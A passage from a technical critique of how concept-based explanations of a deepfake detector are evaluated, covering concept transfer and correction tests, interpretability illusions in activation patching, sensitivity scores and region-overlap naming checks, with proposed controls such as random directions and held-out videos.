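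The number of concepts also affects the score. By the reasoning about size, 12 random directions in a 25-dimensional space carry 48% of the variation and 24 carry 96%. Transfer success alone would therefore favour explanations with more concepts, whether or not the extra concepts were any good. Publishing the score for every number of concepts tried, alongside the score for the same number of control directions, would show where the learned concepts have the largest advantage.

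Testing on held-out data guards against a transfer that succeeds by luck. The experimenter fixes the directions and their number using one set of images, then runs the transfer test once on another. For FaceForensics++, all frames from a video have to go in the same set, because two frames from the same video are almost the same picture. A real video and the fakes made from it should also stay in the same set.

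### Dormant pathways

A transfer may also succeed by changing something in the network that ordinary inputs never change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for subspace activation patching, an interchange intervention on a chosen direction or set of directions. Patching a single direction is the same operation as transferring one concept whose decoding and encoding directions coincide.

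The construction combines two directions. The causally disconnected direction varies between inputs but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The dormant direction has roughly the same value for every input but would change the output if set to an unusual value. Patching along the sum of the two uses the variation in the disconnected direction to change the value of the dormant one.

Their toy network turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value is unused and the second is 0 for every input, so the third carries the signal and the output is *x*. If we run the network on 1 and patch in its state for 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to unit length, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces exactly the output for 5 without changing the third value, which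 normally carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go somewhere and John then hands something over. It uses information about which name came first to find the right ending, "Mary". They trained one direction to carry that information in the hidden units of an MLP layer, a processing block that earlier research had found to play no significant part in the task. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

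Every patch was meant to make the model give the wrong name. The table shows how much of the score gap between the two names the patch removed on average, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. A value above 100% for the gap means the wrong name scored higher on average.

| Patched part | Gap removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
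| MLP, all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore eliminated most of the effect, and replacing all the hidden units did not produce the effect at all. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Results were similar for 100-dimensional subspaces, with the model giving the wrong name in 13% of cases for the MLP and 89% for the residual stream. Using many directions, as the deepfake study does, therefore does not by itself prevent a transfer from succeeding without faithful concepts.

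They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, adding only the resulting change to the real layer's output. This direction reduced the score gap even more than the original MLP direction had. The reduction is hard to attribute to something the method discovered in the layer, because a random layer has learned nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that removing the disconnected part can make even a good direction fail the check. In the toy network, both sides accept that the third hidden value carries the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), contains a part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose changes to the second and third hidden values cancel out in the output. Patching 5 into 1 along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check removes 80% of the correct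 direction's effect.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The model gets 91.6% of the sentences right, so they consider a patch that works 4.2% of the time a failed search rather than a misleading success. The score gap can shrink a lot without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, and argue that a model often spreads a signal over several components. Three components that each removed half of the gap would together be enough to change the answer.

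Another experiment had used a direction to make a larger model, GPT-2 XL, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that the direction came from a single pair of facts and was not tested on others. It only needed to represent "return the other example's answer", much like the concept above whose coefficient was the score.

The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. Their counterexample means that the removal check alone can't settle a case, but the random-weight result is a good reason not to accept a successful patch without further checks.

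The deepfake study is less exposed to this problem than the MLP experiment. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at bottlenecks, where all the information has to pass, and the output of Xception's 12th block is one. It also helps that Doumanoglou and colleagues estimate encoding directions from the covariance between the patch embeddings and the concept's reading. If a concept reads the first hidden value of the toy network, its estimated encoding direction is (1, 0, 1), which leaves out the second value because that value never varies. But the concept still reads a value that nothing in the network uses, and its transfers succeed because the third value varies with the first.

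### Hybrids that no image produces

The hidden values (3, 2, 1) in the toy network are off-distribution, since no input produces them. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions create only states that inputs can produce. That is true when a patch replaces the whole layer, but a patch along one direction can create a state that no input produces. Each patch in the table takes the network's state for 1 and brings in information from its state for 5.

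| Patch | Hidden values | Output | Input that produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | None |
| Along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | None |
| Read the first value, write along (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 |

Even the patch along the true signal produces an off-distribution state, so being off-distribution doesn't by itself discredit an explanation. But a network's response to such a state may have little to do with its response to real inputs. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that the MLP output barely distinguished the two name orders before the patch, but distinguished them strongly and in the opposite direction afterward.

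A full concept transfer takes all the coefficients from one image and the base component from another, so only the combination is new. Transferring a single concept is riskier because it can also mix coefficients that rarely occur together. If "fake-nose" is moved from a DeepFakes face to a real one, the result will often also contain a strong "real-nose" concept. In the test set of Vanian and colleagues, "real-nose" occurs in 91.8% of real faces and 5.4% of DeepFakes faces, while "fake-nose" occurs in 1.1% and 91.4%, so few images of either kind can contain both. Single-concept transfers reveal more about individual concepts, but the resulting hybrids are less like what the detector normally processes.

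An experimenter can check how unusual the hybrids are by measuring the distance from each one to the nearest representation of a real image from another video, and comparing it with the same distance for unedited images. If transfers succeed about as often for hybrids within the normal range as for hybrids outside it, the score doesn't depend on unusual hybrids.

### Maps that can fit any network

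The concepts in a transfer test are linear directions, and the score would mean much less without that restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study alignment maps, which translate a network's internal state into the variables of a proposed algorithm so that an interchange intervention can swap a variable and translate the result back. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

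One of these assumptions is that different inputs lead to different hidden states. Each hidden state then identifies its input, so a sufficiently powerful map can compute whatever the algorithm needs from it, and the match reflects the map's computation rather than the network's.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. Although these models had learned nothing, the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task. They also obtained a match for the smallest trained models in their set, which can't do the task. Somewhat encouragingly, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so a map's complexity is informative. But they know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy once maps can be nonlinear.

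Their proof doesn't apply to 16 linear directions, but it does mean the experimenter should fix the type of map and the number of directions before looking at the score. Someone who got a poor result with linear directions, then tried increasingly flexible maps until the transfers worked, would learn very little about the detector.

It also suggests repeating the whole procedure, including learning the directions, on an untrained copy of the detector as another control. This copy might give nearly every image the same label, so the experimenter may have to adjust its decision threshold to get pairs of images with different labels. If the transfers still succeeded about as often, the score would reflect the procedure rather than what the detector had learned.

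### What a controlled score supports

If a set of concepts transfers well on differing pairs from held-out videos, and clearly outperforms the control directions, with hybrids in the normal range, that is good evidence that the chosen subspace is sufficient for the prediction at that layer. The base component still contains everything else the layer represents about the source, and it could have outweighed the transferred concepts but rarely did.

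Vanian and colleagues conclude that their concepts are the primary drivers of the output. A controlled transfer score could support that claim for the 16 concepts together, but not for a single concept such as "fake-mouth". It also would not show that the subspace is the only one that works. In the toy network, the first and third hidden values are always equal, so a concept based on either one can transfer perfectly. If principal components transferred as well as the concepts, the concepts might still be more readable, but the transfer test would give no reason to prefer them.

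A low score can also have several causes. The concepts may be wrong, or they may be right but incomplete, with the rest of the evidence in the base component. The network may represent a feature in a way that no single direction captures. The hybrids may be so unusual that the upper part responds erratically, or the target's concepts may land on the wrong part of the source's face.

A low score for a single concept can be misleading, because several concepts may produce the effect together. When Wu and colleagues patched the output of one attention layer in GPT-2, they reached about 48% accuracy. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads. Each head scored 0% on its own, which would have suggested that none of them mattered, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues identified those two by leaving out one head at a time and looking for the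 largest drop in accuracy. The equivalent for the deepfake detector would be to transfer 15 concepts and leave out "fake-mouth".

Control directions can narrow down the cause of a low score. If 16 principal components transfer well where 16 concepts fail, a small linear subspace is enough to transfer the prediction, but the concepts do not capture it. If both fail, the experimenter can add principal components until the transfers work, as they eventually must because the hybrid becomes a copy of the target. The number required shows how widely the information behind the prediction is spread across the layer's dimensions.

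## Correcting misclassified images by editing concepts

In the correction test, the experimenter chooses the new coefficients to produce a particular answer, whereas in a concept transfer they come from a real image. A high score is therefore easier to reach in the correction test and harder to interpret.

### Choosing which concepts to edit

Vanian and colleagues edit only concepts that reliably move the verdict. They find them with the sensitivity score that also helped to name the concepts. It is called RCAV (Robust Concept Activation Vectors), and Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. The method pushes an image's representation *h* a fixed distance *α* along the concept's direction *s* and compares the probability *p* of a class before and after:

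Δ = *p*(*h* + *αs*) − *p*(*h*).

It does this for every image in a dataset and counts how often the probability rises. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the score is

*S* = 2 × (share of images with Δ > 0) − 1.

A concept qualifies for editing if its score for a class is above 0.9 or below −0.9, which means that strengthening it moves that class's probability in the same direction in more than 95% of the images. "Fake-mouth", for example, scores 0.97 for "fake", so strengthening it raised that probability in about 98.5% of the images.

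The score doesn't measure the size of the change. A push that raises the probability by 0.001 in every image scores 1, and so does a push that raises it by 0.5. Doumanoglou and colleagues give this as one reason a seemingly irrelevant concept can score highly. Counting yes-or-no outcomes may also make a score unstable. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) criticise TCAV, an older sensitivity test, for this kind of counting because the variance of the score doesn't shrink in some critical cases. They analyse TCAV rather than RCAV, but the concern is similar.

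A meaningless direction can score highly too. If the upper part of the network were linear, a push along any fixed direction would change the gap between the two class scores by the same amount in every image. Every direction that had any effect, even a random one, would then score exactly 1 or −1. The usual safeguard is a permutation test. Doumanoglou's version shuffles the labels that mark which patches contain the concept, fits a new direction to the shuffled labels, and repeats this 100 times to see whether the real concept's score differs clearly from the scores obtained with shuffled labels.

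The upper part of Vanian and colleagues' detector isn't linear, and a score like the 0.09 of "real-mouth" for "real" confirms that the same push can have opposite effects on different images. But they don't report a test with random directions, so it is hard to know how demanding a threshold of 0.9 is.

### Editing the chosen concepts

An edit sets the reading of a concept in a patch to a chosen value *t*. If the decoding direction *w* has an inner product of 1 with the encoding direction *s*, the edited patch is

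*x*′ = *x* + (*t* − *w* · *x*)*s*.

For each image, Vanian and colleagues go through the candidate concepts and do one of three things:

- If a concept favours the wrong class, they remove it by setting its reading to a low quantile of the values they measured beforehand.
- If a concept favours the right class, they add it by setting its reading to a high quantile. An added concept also needs a location, so they pick a random image in which the concept is active and borrow its mask, which marks the patches where the concept occurs.
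- If a concept is already present or absent in the way that suits the right class, they leave it alone.

They don't give the quantiles, but they describe the method as similar to that of Doumanoglou and colleagues, who used the lowest and highest 0.005% in one example. Only one patch in 20,000 has a reading beyond each of those cutoffs. If the readings followed a bell curve, each cutoff would be 3.9 standard deviations from the mean. With values like these, adding "real-eyes" to a face would give it a stronger "real-eyes" reading than almost any actual patch has.

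In the three-channel example from the transfer test, the source was (3, 0, 2), and its score of 1 meant "fake". Suppose the face was real. The first concept has a reading of 3, and each unit of it raises the score by 0.5, towards "fake". If the low quantile is 0, removing the concept means subtracting 3*s*₁, which leaves (0, 0, 0.5). The new score is −0.5, so the network now correctly classifies the face as real.

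### The published results

In Vanian and colleagues' step-by-step example, removing "fake-mouth" and "fake-skin" and adding "real-eyes" helped to flip a face's label from "fake" to "real". They don't say whether the face was real, so the change could have either corrected an error or introduced one.

It isn't clear why "real-eyes" qualified. Its score for "real" is 0.84, below the threshold, so it could qualify only through its score for "fake", and the paper doesn't say which class's score has to pass. The two scores can differ a lot in size, since "fake-mouth" has 0.97 for "fake" and −0.38 for "real". This is odd because the two probabilities in a two-label detector add up to 1. A push that raises one must lower the other by the same amount, so scores from the same images should be equal and opposite. Perhaps each class was scored on its own images, or the scores came from raw class scores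 instead of probabilities.

They then repeated the analysis on 20 images, five for each combination of true label and prediction. For the ten images the detector had classified as real, the edits lowered the average "real" score and raised the average "fake" score. For the ten it had classified as fake, the edits did the opposite.

The detector had classified half of these 20 images correctly before they were edited. The edits pushed all 20 away from the detector's original answer, which improved the result for the ten misclassified images and worsened it for the other ten. Vanian and colleagues treat this consistent trend as evidence that the detector systematically relies on these concepts. It is better evidence that the edits can push the scores in either direction, whether or not the detector has made an error.

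The authors don't say how many misclassified images they tested to get their 99.8% success rate, but there must have been at least 400, unless they rounded in an unusual way. With one failure, the rate rounds to 99.8% only if there were between 400 and 666 images, and with two failures, only if there were between 800 and 1,333. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a high score on a sample of that size, although many of the images could be nearly identical frames from a few videos.

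They also don't separate real faces that the detector classified as fake from fakes it classified as real. In a legal dispute, the first error could discredit authentic evidence and the second could let a forgery pass as genuine.

### Why a flipped label is weak evidence

The detector has only two labels, so correcting an error is the same as flipping the label. A procedure that flipped every label without looking at the image would score 100% on the correction test. If the detector were 95% accurate on 10,000 images, this procedure would fix 500 errors and create 9,500 new ones, but the correction score would include only the 500 fixes.

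Flipping an answer is also easy if the edit can be as large as necessary. Suppose the wrong class is ahead by *g*, and each unit of movement along some direction reduces the lead by *c*. If the upper part of the network is linear, the label flips once the movement exceeds *g*/*c*. Any direction with a nonzero effect will work if the movement has the right sign. In the three-channel example, adding 1.1 to the third channel, which neither concept involves, gives (3, 0, 3.1) and a score of −0.1. This also corrects the error, with a movement only about a third as long as the one that removed the first concept.

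When the upper part of the network is nonlinear, the effect of pushing the representation along a concept direction can fade or reverse as the representation moves. But the threshold of 0.9 selects directions for which this rarely happens at the tested distance. Because the experimenter chooses concepts that move the output in a known direction and then edits them in that direction, a low correction score would be surprising. A high score adds little evidence beyond the sensitivity scores, except that the combined changes were large enough to flip the label.

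The experimenter also knows the right label throughout, which is reasonable in an experiment but makes it possible to retry until an edit succeeds. Vanian and colleagues choose each mask at random, and they don't say whether they drew another one when an edit failed. If each edit had a 50% chance of working, independently of earlier attempts, allowing up to nine attempts per image would give a success rate of 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.8%. Nothing in their description suggests that they did this, but the example shows why the results should include the number of attempts.

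### A sensitive concept that no image contains

The unnamed concept c13 is a particular problem for the correction test because it has a high sensitivity score even though no image contains it. The table compares it with three other concepts.

| Concept | Name | Score for "real" | Present in real faces | Present in DeepFakes faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c8 | real-upper-nose-low-forehead | 0.98 | 84.3% | 13.8% |
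| c13 | none | 0.98 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| c11 | real-eyes | 0.84 | 84.3% | 6.5% |
| c15 | real-mouth | 0.09 | 89.4% | 6.7% |

The score can't distinguish c13 from c8, which is present in most real faces. C13 may be a by-product of fixing the number of concepts in advance, which Vanian and colleagues say can produce redundant directions.

With a score of 0.98, c13 qualifies for editing. However, the published method seems unable to add it, because it takes a mask from an image in which the concept is active, and almost no such images exist. The paper doesn't report whether c13 was excluded or placed some other way. If it was added, the resulting corrections would depend on something that photographs almost never contain, so they would not show how the detector normally reaches its answers.

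The concept "real-mouth" separates real faces from DeepFakes faces about as well as "real-eyes" does, but the correction test excludes it because its influence is negligible.

### A stricter correction test

These problems are fixable, and the fixes need no new technique. A stricter test could have four steps:

1. Using training images only, decide which concepts to edit, which values to set, where to place them and in what order. Also set an edit budget, which is the greatest total distance that the edits may move a representation.
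2. Apply these edits to every misclassified image from a set of held-out videos. Record how many concepts and how much distance it took to flip the label, and count a failure if the budget runs out.
3. Repeat the test with random directions, moving the representation the same distance each time.
4. Apply the same kind of edits to correctly classified images, aiming for the wrong label, and record how often this breaks the prediction.

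The random directions should have the same advantages as the concepts. The experimenter should draw many of them, keep only those that pass the threshold of 0.9, and move along each one in whichever direction favours the right label. Otherwise the experiment compares directions selected for their effect with unselected ones. As with the control directions for concept transfer, it makes sense to draw the random directions from the roughly 25 dimensions in which the representations mainly vary.

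Random directions will probably succeed often if the budget is large. If the part of the network above the edited layer is linear, one direction flips the label in the shortest distance. A random direction in a 25-dimensional space containing this shortest direction typically has a cosine of about 1/5 with it, so the movement has to be about five times as long. In a full space of 1,024 channels, the typical cosine is 1/32 and the movement has to be 32 times as long. The useful result is therefore the success rate at each budget. It would be good evidence for the concepts if concept edits flipped 80% of errors at a distance where the selected random directions flipped 20%, but almost no evidence if both flipped 99.8% at a large distance.

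The number of concepts edited matters because people use concept explanations one sentence at a time. If removing "fake-mouth" alone corrects an error, the sentence "the detector was misled by the mouth" is at least a candidate explanation, but if the correction takes nine edits, that sentence leaves out most of the correction. The published step-by-step example doesn't show how many edits its face needed, because each edit builds on the earlier ones. The "real-eyes" edit might have been enough without the two removals. With 16 concepts, testing each one alone and then every pair would take 136 runs, and would find the smallest set that works if one or two concepts are enough.

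Misclassified images may be easier to flip simply because the detector was less confident about them, so the fourth step should compare correct predictions with errors of similar initial confidence. If both groups flip equally often, the edits can control the detector but don't identify anything specific to its errors.

### Steering, explaining and repairing

When researchers say that concept edits correct an error, they might mean that the edits steer the output, explain why the network was wrong, or repair the network. Evidence for steering is much easier to get than evidence for an explanation or a repair.

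Doumanoglou and colleagues steered a place-recognition network that had classified a photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. When they replaced the encoding of the road with that of a building, the label changed to outdoor apartment building, with 22% confidence. When they instead replaced the encoding of the building in the original with that of an aeroplane, the label changed to runway, with 57% confidence. In both cases, the label changed only when they added the new concept, not when they just removed the old one.

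This result is more informative than a flip between "real" and "fake" because the network has hundreds of possible labels. A careless edit could have produced any of them, yet the new labels made sense. However, the evidence is only two edits to one photograph, which the network had classified correctly from the start.

An edit that corrects a label does not necessarily explain the error. For example, a detector might classify a NeuralTextures fake as real. Adding a strong "fake-nose" concept might well correct the label, but few NeuralTextures fakes have that concept. The edit would show that the detector could have caught a different fake with an artefact on the nose, but not which evidence of manipulation it missed in this one.

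Removing "real-nose-mouth" would be closer to an explanation, because 76.4% of NeuralTextures fakes have that concept. If the label flipped when the experimenter lowered the concept to a level typical of patches without it, the detector's error would depend on something present in the representation. The same applies to a real face classified as fake. The experimenter should lower only concepts that crossed their thresholds and set them to typical values rather than extreme ones.

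Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, designed a method specifically for explaining errors. In their example, a network classifies a zebra as an African hunting dog. The method searches for a weighted combination of concepts that would produce the right label when added to the representation, such as more stripes and fewer polka dots. With *h* as the representation, *C* as the bank of concept vectors and *v* as the weights, it minimises

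loss(correct label, *f*(*h* + *vC*)) + *α*|*v*|₁ + *β*|*v*|₂.

The loss is low when the upper part of the network, *f*, gives the correct label. The other two terms penalise large weights and favour using few concepts. Here *α* is a penalty strength, not a distance.

The search also limits each weight, so it can't add a concept that is already in the image, remove one that is already absent, or raise one above its highest level in the training images. The deepfake study's quantiles and its rule for leaving some concepts alone have a similar purpose, but that study has no equivalent of the penalty on using many concepts. Limiting each concept separately doesn't guarantee a realistic result, because a combination of ordinary levels can still be outside the training distribution.

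Like the correction test, this method uses the true label, and it searches for an edit that works, so a high success rate at flipping labels would be little evidence in its favour. Abid and colleagues use a better test, in which they create networks whose errors have a known cause. They built 20 training sets with five kinds of animal, and in each set one kind appeared only with a particular extra feature. In one example, every dog was in the snow. A network trained on these pictures tends to misclassify dogs without snow, so a good explanation of such an error should rank snow near the top. They report that the method identified the planted cause from a single misclassified image.

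The same check would work for a deepfake detector. An experimenter could put a small mark near the mouth of every fake in the training set, train a detector on those images, and collect the unmarked fakes it misses. If the smallest successful edit usually added the concept for the mark, that would support the claim that concept edits can explain errors. If many other concepts worked just as well, that would show that a successful correction doesn't identify the cause of an error.

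In the snow example, adding snow to a dog's representation corrects the label and so helps explain the error, but the network still relies on snow. Adding snow to every image wouldn't fix that reliance. A repair must also work on new images whose labels aren't yet known.

### Repairing a network with a fixed edit

Doumanoglou and colleagues tried to repair a small network that recognises chess pieces. They put the word "rook" in the corner of half of the rook images in the training set. The network learned to depend on this watermark so heavily that it classified every watermarked test image as a rook. Their method found the watermark as one of six concepts, without being given any information about it. The encoding direction it found for the watermark had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a direction calculated from images known to contain the watermark.

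The same rule then edits every patch of every image, without using the true label. It subtracts the watermark's encoding direction in proportion to how confidently the concept detector finds the watermark. The target is the average reading of patches without a watermark.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Without watermark | 93% | 92% |
| With watermark | 34% | 65% |
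| Both | 64% | 78% |

This success rate is much lower than 99.8%, but it is better evidence because the researchers measured the errors the edit introduced as well as those it corrected, and compared the edit with random directions of the same strength. A random direction brought no improvement in nine of ten trials and added 15 percentage points in the tenth, about half of what the watermark direction added.

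The repair was incomplete, as accuracy on watermarked images stayed well below the 93% the network had reached on clean ones. It also did some damage that does not show in the overall figures. Among clean images, the share of rooks the network recognised fell from 92% to 82%, while the share of knights rose from 95% to 100%. The test set had only about 63 different pictures, so the fall amounts to about two rooks. The researchers had also planted the flaw themselves and knew which concept to suppress.

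Subtracting the decoding direction instead of the encoding direction did not improve accuracy. Pahde and colleagues explain why this can happen in *Navigating Neural Space*. A linear classifier adjusts its weights to separate two groups as well as possible, so it also picks up signals unrelated to the concept. Its weights can then be good for detecting the concept but point in the wrong direction for changing it. A correction could therefore fail because the editing direction is poor, even if the network uses the concept.

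Nobody has shown that any of the deepfake detector's 16 concepts is a flaw of this sort, and suppressing a useful one could easily do harm. "Fake-nose-mouth" is present in 23.6% of real faces, so removing it everywhere might prevent some false alarms. But it is also present in 81.7% of Face2Face fakes, so without it the detector might miss many more of them. Only a test on all images, including those the detector already gets right, would show whether removing it helps overall.

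### Correcting errors without knowing the answer

A correction method for everyday use has to detect wrong predictions on its own. *TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) trains image classifiers that can attempt this. The classifiers are meant to work on kinds of images that were not in their training data, such as sketches when they were trained on photographs. During training, the network learns to locate concepts such as a bird's beak or a guitar's strings, and the researchers store an average representation of each concept, called its signature.

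When the trained network classifies a new image, the procedure checks whether the concepts for the predicted class match their signatures. In one example, the network classifies a person as a guitar. A guitar should have strings and knobs, but the regions the network relied on don't resemble either. The procedure treats this mismatch as a sign of an error, masks those regions and classifies the image again. It repeats this until the concepts match the new prediction or it reaches a maximum number of attempts.

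Unlike the deepfake correction test, this procedure can overlook an error, change a correct answer, or replace one wrong answer with another. All of these failures lower its ordinary accuracy, so the damage doesn't need a separate measure. Agarwal and colleagues report an average improvement of 12% over the best earlier methods across four standard image datasets, but that figure is for the whole approach, including the special training, not the correction step alone.

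The special training is also a limitation, because TIDE builds a new classifier that relies on chosen concepts, whereas the deepfake study explains an existing detector. Masking a region is also a cruder edit than changing a concept coefficient, since it removes everything in that region. Still, an experimenter could apply the stopping rule to a deepfake detector, deciding when to edit its representation from its concepts and prediction alone, and then measure accuracy on all images.

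### Correcting the concepts in a bottleneck model

Concept bottleneck models are designed to let people edit their concepts. Such a model first predicts a list of concepts, such as a bird's "yellow belly" or "black crown", and then uses only those concepts to predict the label. A person who notices a wrong concept can correct its value and rerun the final step.

In this intervention, the person sets the concept to whatever is true of the image, even if that doesn't make the right label more likely. If correcting "yellow belly" also corrects the species, the mistaken belly colour is a good explanation of the error. The deepfake test differs because the experimenter chooses the edit based on the right label, without checking whether the face really has the artefact that the edit adds or removes.

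The explanation still depends on the value named "yellow belly" measuring yellow bellies. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show that this isn't guaranteed for models made by inserting a concept layer into a trained network. When they replaced the learned concepts with random combinations of the network's internal values, the models still reached competitive accuracy.

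An intervention on random directions might also succeed, for much the same reason that enough of them can copy a whole image in a concept transfer. If the network's representations lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace, *m* random combinations are almost always enough to reconstruct a representation exactly. If the original network's last step was linear, the new final step can undo the mixing and reproduce the original answers. Overwriting one of the random values would then change the reconstruction and might flip the label, even though the value has no meaning. A successful intervention alone is therefore not evidence that the concept has the right name.

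Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two sources of error in learned concepts. The concept layer may have learned from a separate set of images in which the concept looks different, or from labels that another AI model supplied. Random mistakes in those labels can cancel out, but the layer learns consistent ones. For example, if the labelling model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, the concept layer learns to do the same. Overwriting "sky" but not "clouds" then gives the final step a combination that was rare or absent in its training, so its output may be unreliable.

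They also use "faithful" differently. They call a concept layer faithful if its values match the concepts in the image, regardless of how the final step uses them. A bottleneck intervention can explain an error only if the concept value matches the image and the label depends on that value.

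## What looking at the concepts can and cannot show

An explanation that attributes a classification to a mouth artefact is partly a claim about the image. People usually check that part by looking at example images, maps and heatmaps, or by measuring how well a concept's location matches a labelled region such as the lips. The names of the deepfake detector's 16 concepts are based largely on such checks.

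### How a concept gets its name

The simplest check is to look at the patches that activate a concept most strongly. Vanian and colleagues used the five strongest examples of each concept. Even a random direction has five strongest examples, so they are informative only if they share something that other images lack. They also show the concept at its most extreme, so they may not be typical of a concept like "fake-mouth", which most DeepFakes test faces contain.

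A presence map shows where a concept occurs in one image. To make one, the experimenter applies the concept detector to every patch, marks the concept as present or absent in each, and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. The map shows the concept's location only approximately. In the standard Xception design, a 299-pixel image becomes a 10 × 10 grid after the 12th block, so each cell is about 30 pixels wide. Each cell also draws on a much larger area of the image, because many layers of filters come before it. A response at the mouth may therefore depend partly on something next to the mouth.

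Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a presence map matches a labelled region. If *M* is the set of pixels marked by the map and *R* is the labelled region, then

IoU = |*M* ∩ *R*| / |*M* ∪ *R*|.

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Vanian and colleagues compared each concept with 19 regions, such as the nose, hair and lower lip. Another program outlined these regions, so the reference labels may contain errors too. The table shows some of the results.

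| Concept | Name | Largest overlap | Overlap with the part in its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| c4 | fake-forehead | hair, 0.30 | no forehead region available |
| c1 | fake-neck | neck, 0.22 | 0.22 |
| c5 | real-nose | nose, 0.19 | 0.19 |
| c15 | real-mouth | lower lip, 0.09 | upper lip 0.05, mouth 0.02 |
| c3 | fake-mouth | lower lip, 0.07 | upper lip 0.02, mouth 0.01 |
| c11 | real-eyes | right eyebrow, 0.07 | 0.01 and 0.02 |
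| c12 | fake-eyes | skin and eyebrows, 0.03 | 0.01 and 0.01 |

The overlap of "fake-forehead" with hair is the highest score for any concept and region. A forehead would count as skin, but the overlap with skin is only 0.04, so the scores alone would suggest the name "hair" or "hairline". However, the forehead borders the hair, so a coarse map could easily cover some of both, and the example patches may have fit the name "forehead" better.

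A concept can be in the right place and still get a low score. An IoU of 0.07 could come from a map that covers the whole lower lip and about 13 times as much area around it, or from a map that lies entirely inside the lip and covers 7% of it. The coarse grid also limits the score. A lip 60 pixels wide and 10 pixels high that fits exactly across two 30-pixel cells would score 600/1,800, or 0.33, even if the detector marked only those two cells.

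The score also depends on how the researchers combined the images. The concept "fake-mouth" is present in fewer than half of the test images. If they pooled the pixels of all images, the lips in the other images would lower the score even if the concept matched the lips perfectly whenever it appeared. Vanian and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the pixels.

In work on other networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues call a detector interpretable if its IoU is above 0.04. By that standard, 12 of the 16 deepfake concepts pass, two are at about 0.04, and "fake-eyes" and the unnamed c13 fail. "Fake-forehead" passes easily because it overlaps with hair, so passing doesn't mean the name is right.

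Overlap with parts of the face can't test the "fake" or "real" prefix in a concept's name either. "Fake-mouth" and "real-mouth" both overlap most with the lower lip, and by similar amounts, so their prefixes have to come from other evidence, such as the sensitivity scores. These names can mislead. "Fake-neck" suggests a manipulated neck, but the concept is present in 96.8% of real test faces. "Real-skin" is present in every image, real or fake.

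An experimenter could use different labels to test prefixes such as "fake-". FaceForensics++ includes the original video for each fake and masks showing which pixels the manipulation changed. With these, the experimenter could check whether "fake-mouth" appears in a manipulated frame but not in the matching original, and whether it appears inside the changed area.

Names can also be too broad. A detector named "grass", for example, might respond to only one kind of grass. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested this on a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, using images with labelled regions. On average, 81% of the patches that a detector marked had its assigned label (its precision). But the detectors found only 20% of the patches with that label (their recall), while detectors trained on the labels found 60%. Combining the detectors that shared a label raised recall to 35%, so different detectors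 covered different parts of the same concept.

### Presence and contribution

A presence map doesn't depend on the upper part of the network, so it can't show whether a concept affects the network's prediction. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore also use contribution maps, which show how much each concept adds to a class score at each position.

The calculation starts with the difference between the image's class score and the score at the neutral point. For a network that finishes by averaging over positions and taking a weighted sum, the contribution of concept *i* at patch *p* to class *c* is proportional to

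(*a*_c · *s*_i) × (*v*_p,i − *v*⁰_p,i).

Here *a*_c is the list of weights for the class and *s*_i is the concept's encoding direction. Their product is the effect of one unit of the concept on the class score, and this effect is the same for every image. The bracket on the right is the local amount of the concept, the difference between its coefficients in the image and in the neutral baseline.

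The three-channel example from the transfer test shows how the two kinds of map can differ. The source's coefficients for the two concepts were 2 and −1. Each unit of the first concept raises the "fake" score by 0.5 and each unit of the second lowers it by 0.5, so the contributions are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and −1 × −0.5 = 0.5. A presence map would show only the first concept, because the second is below its threshold, even though the second concept's absence provides a third of the total contribution toward "fake".

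In an example from Doumanoglou and colleagues, ResNet18 correctly classified a picture of a baseball field with a class score of 19.7. Their breakdown of the score by concept left only 0.28 unexplained. The strongest positive contributions came from the presence of a batter's box and a baseball stadium, and from the absence of a train and a forest road. A contribution map can therefore highlight places where the concept is missing.

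The breakdown includes a correction because the training of the directions had not fully converged. For some concepts, including the train, this correction reversed the sign of the contribution, so a statement like "the network chose baseball field partly because there was no train" may be unreliable.

A small unexplained remainder doesn't show that the individual contributions are right. In the three-channel example, the blended concepts contribute 0 and 1.5, while the original ones contribute 1 and 0.5. Both explanations account for the same total of 1.5, but they divide it differently.

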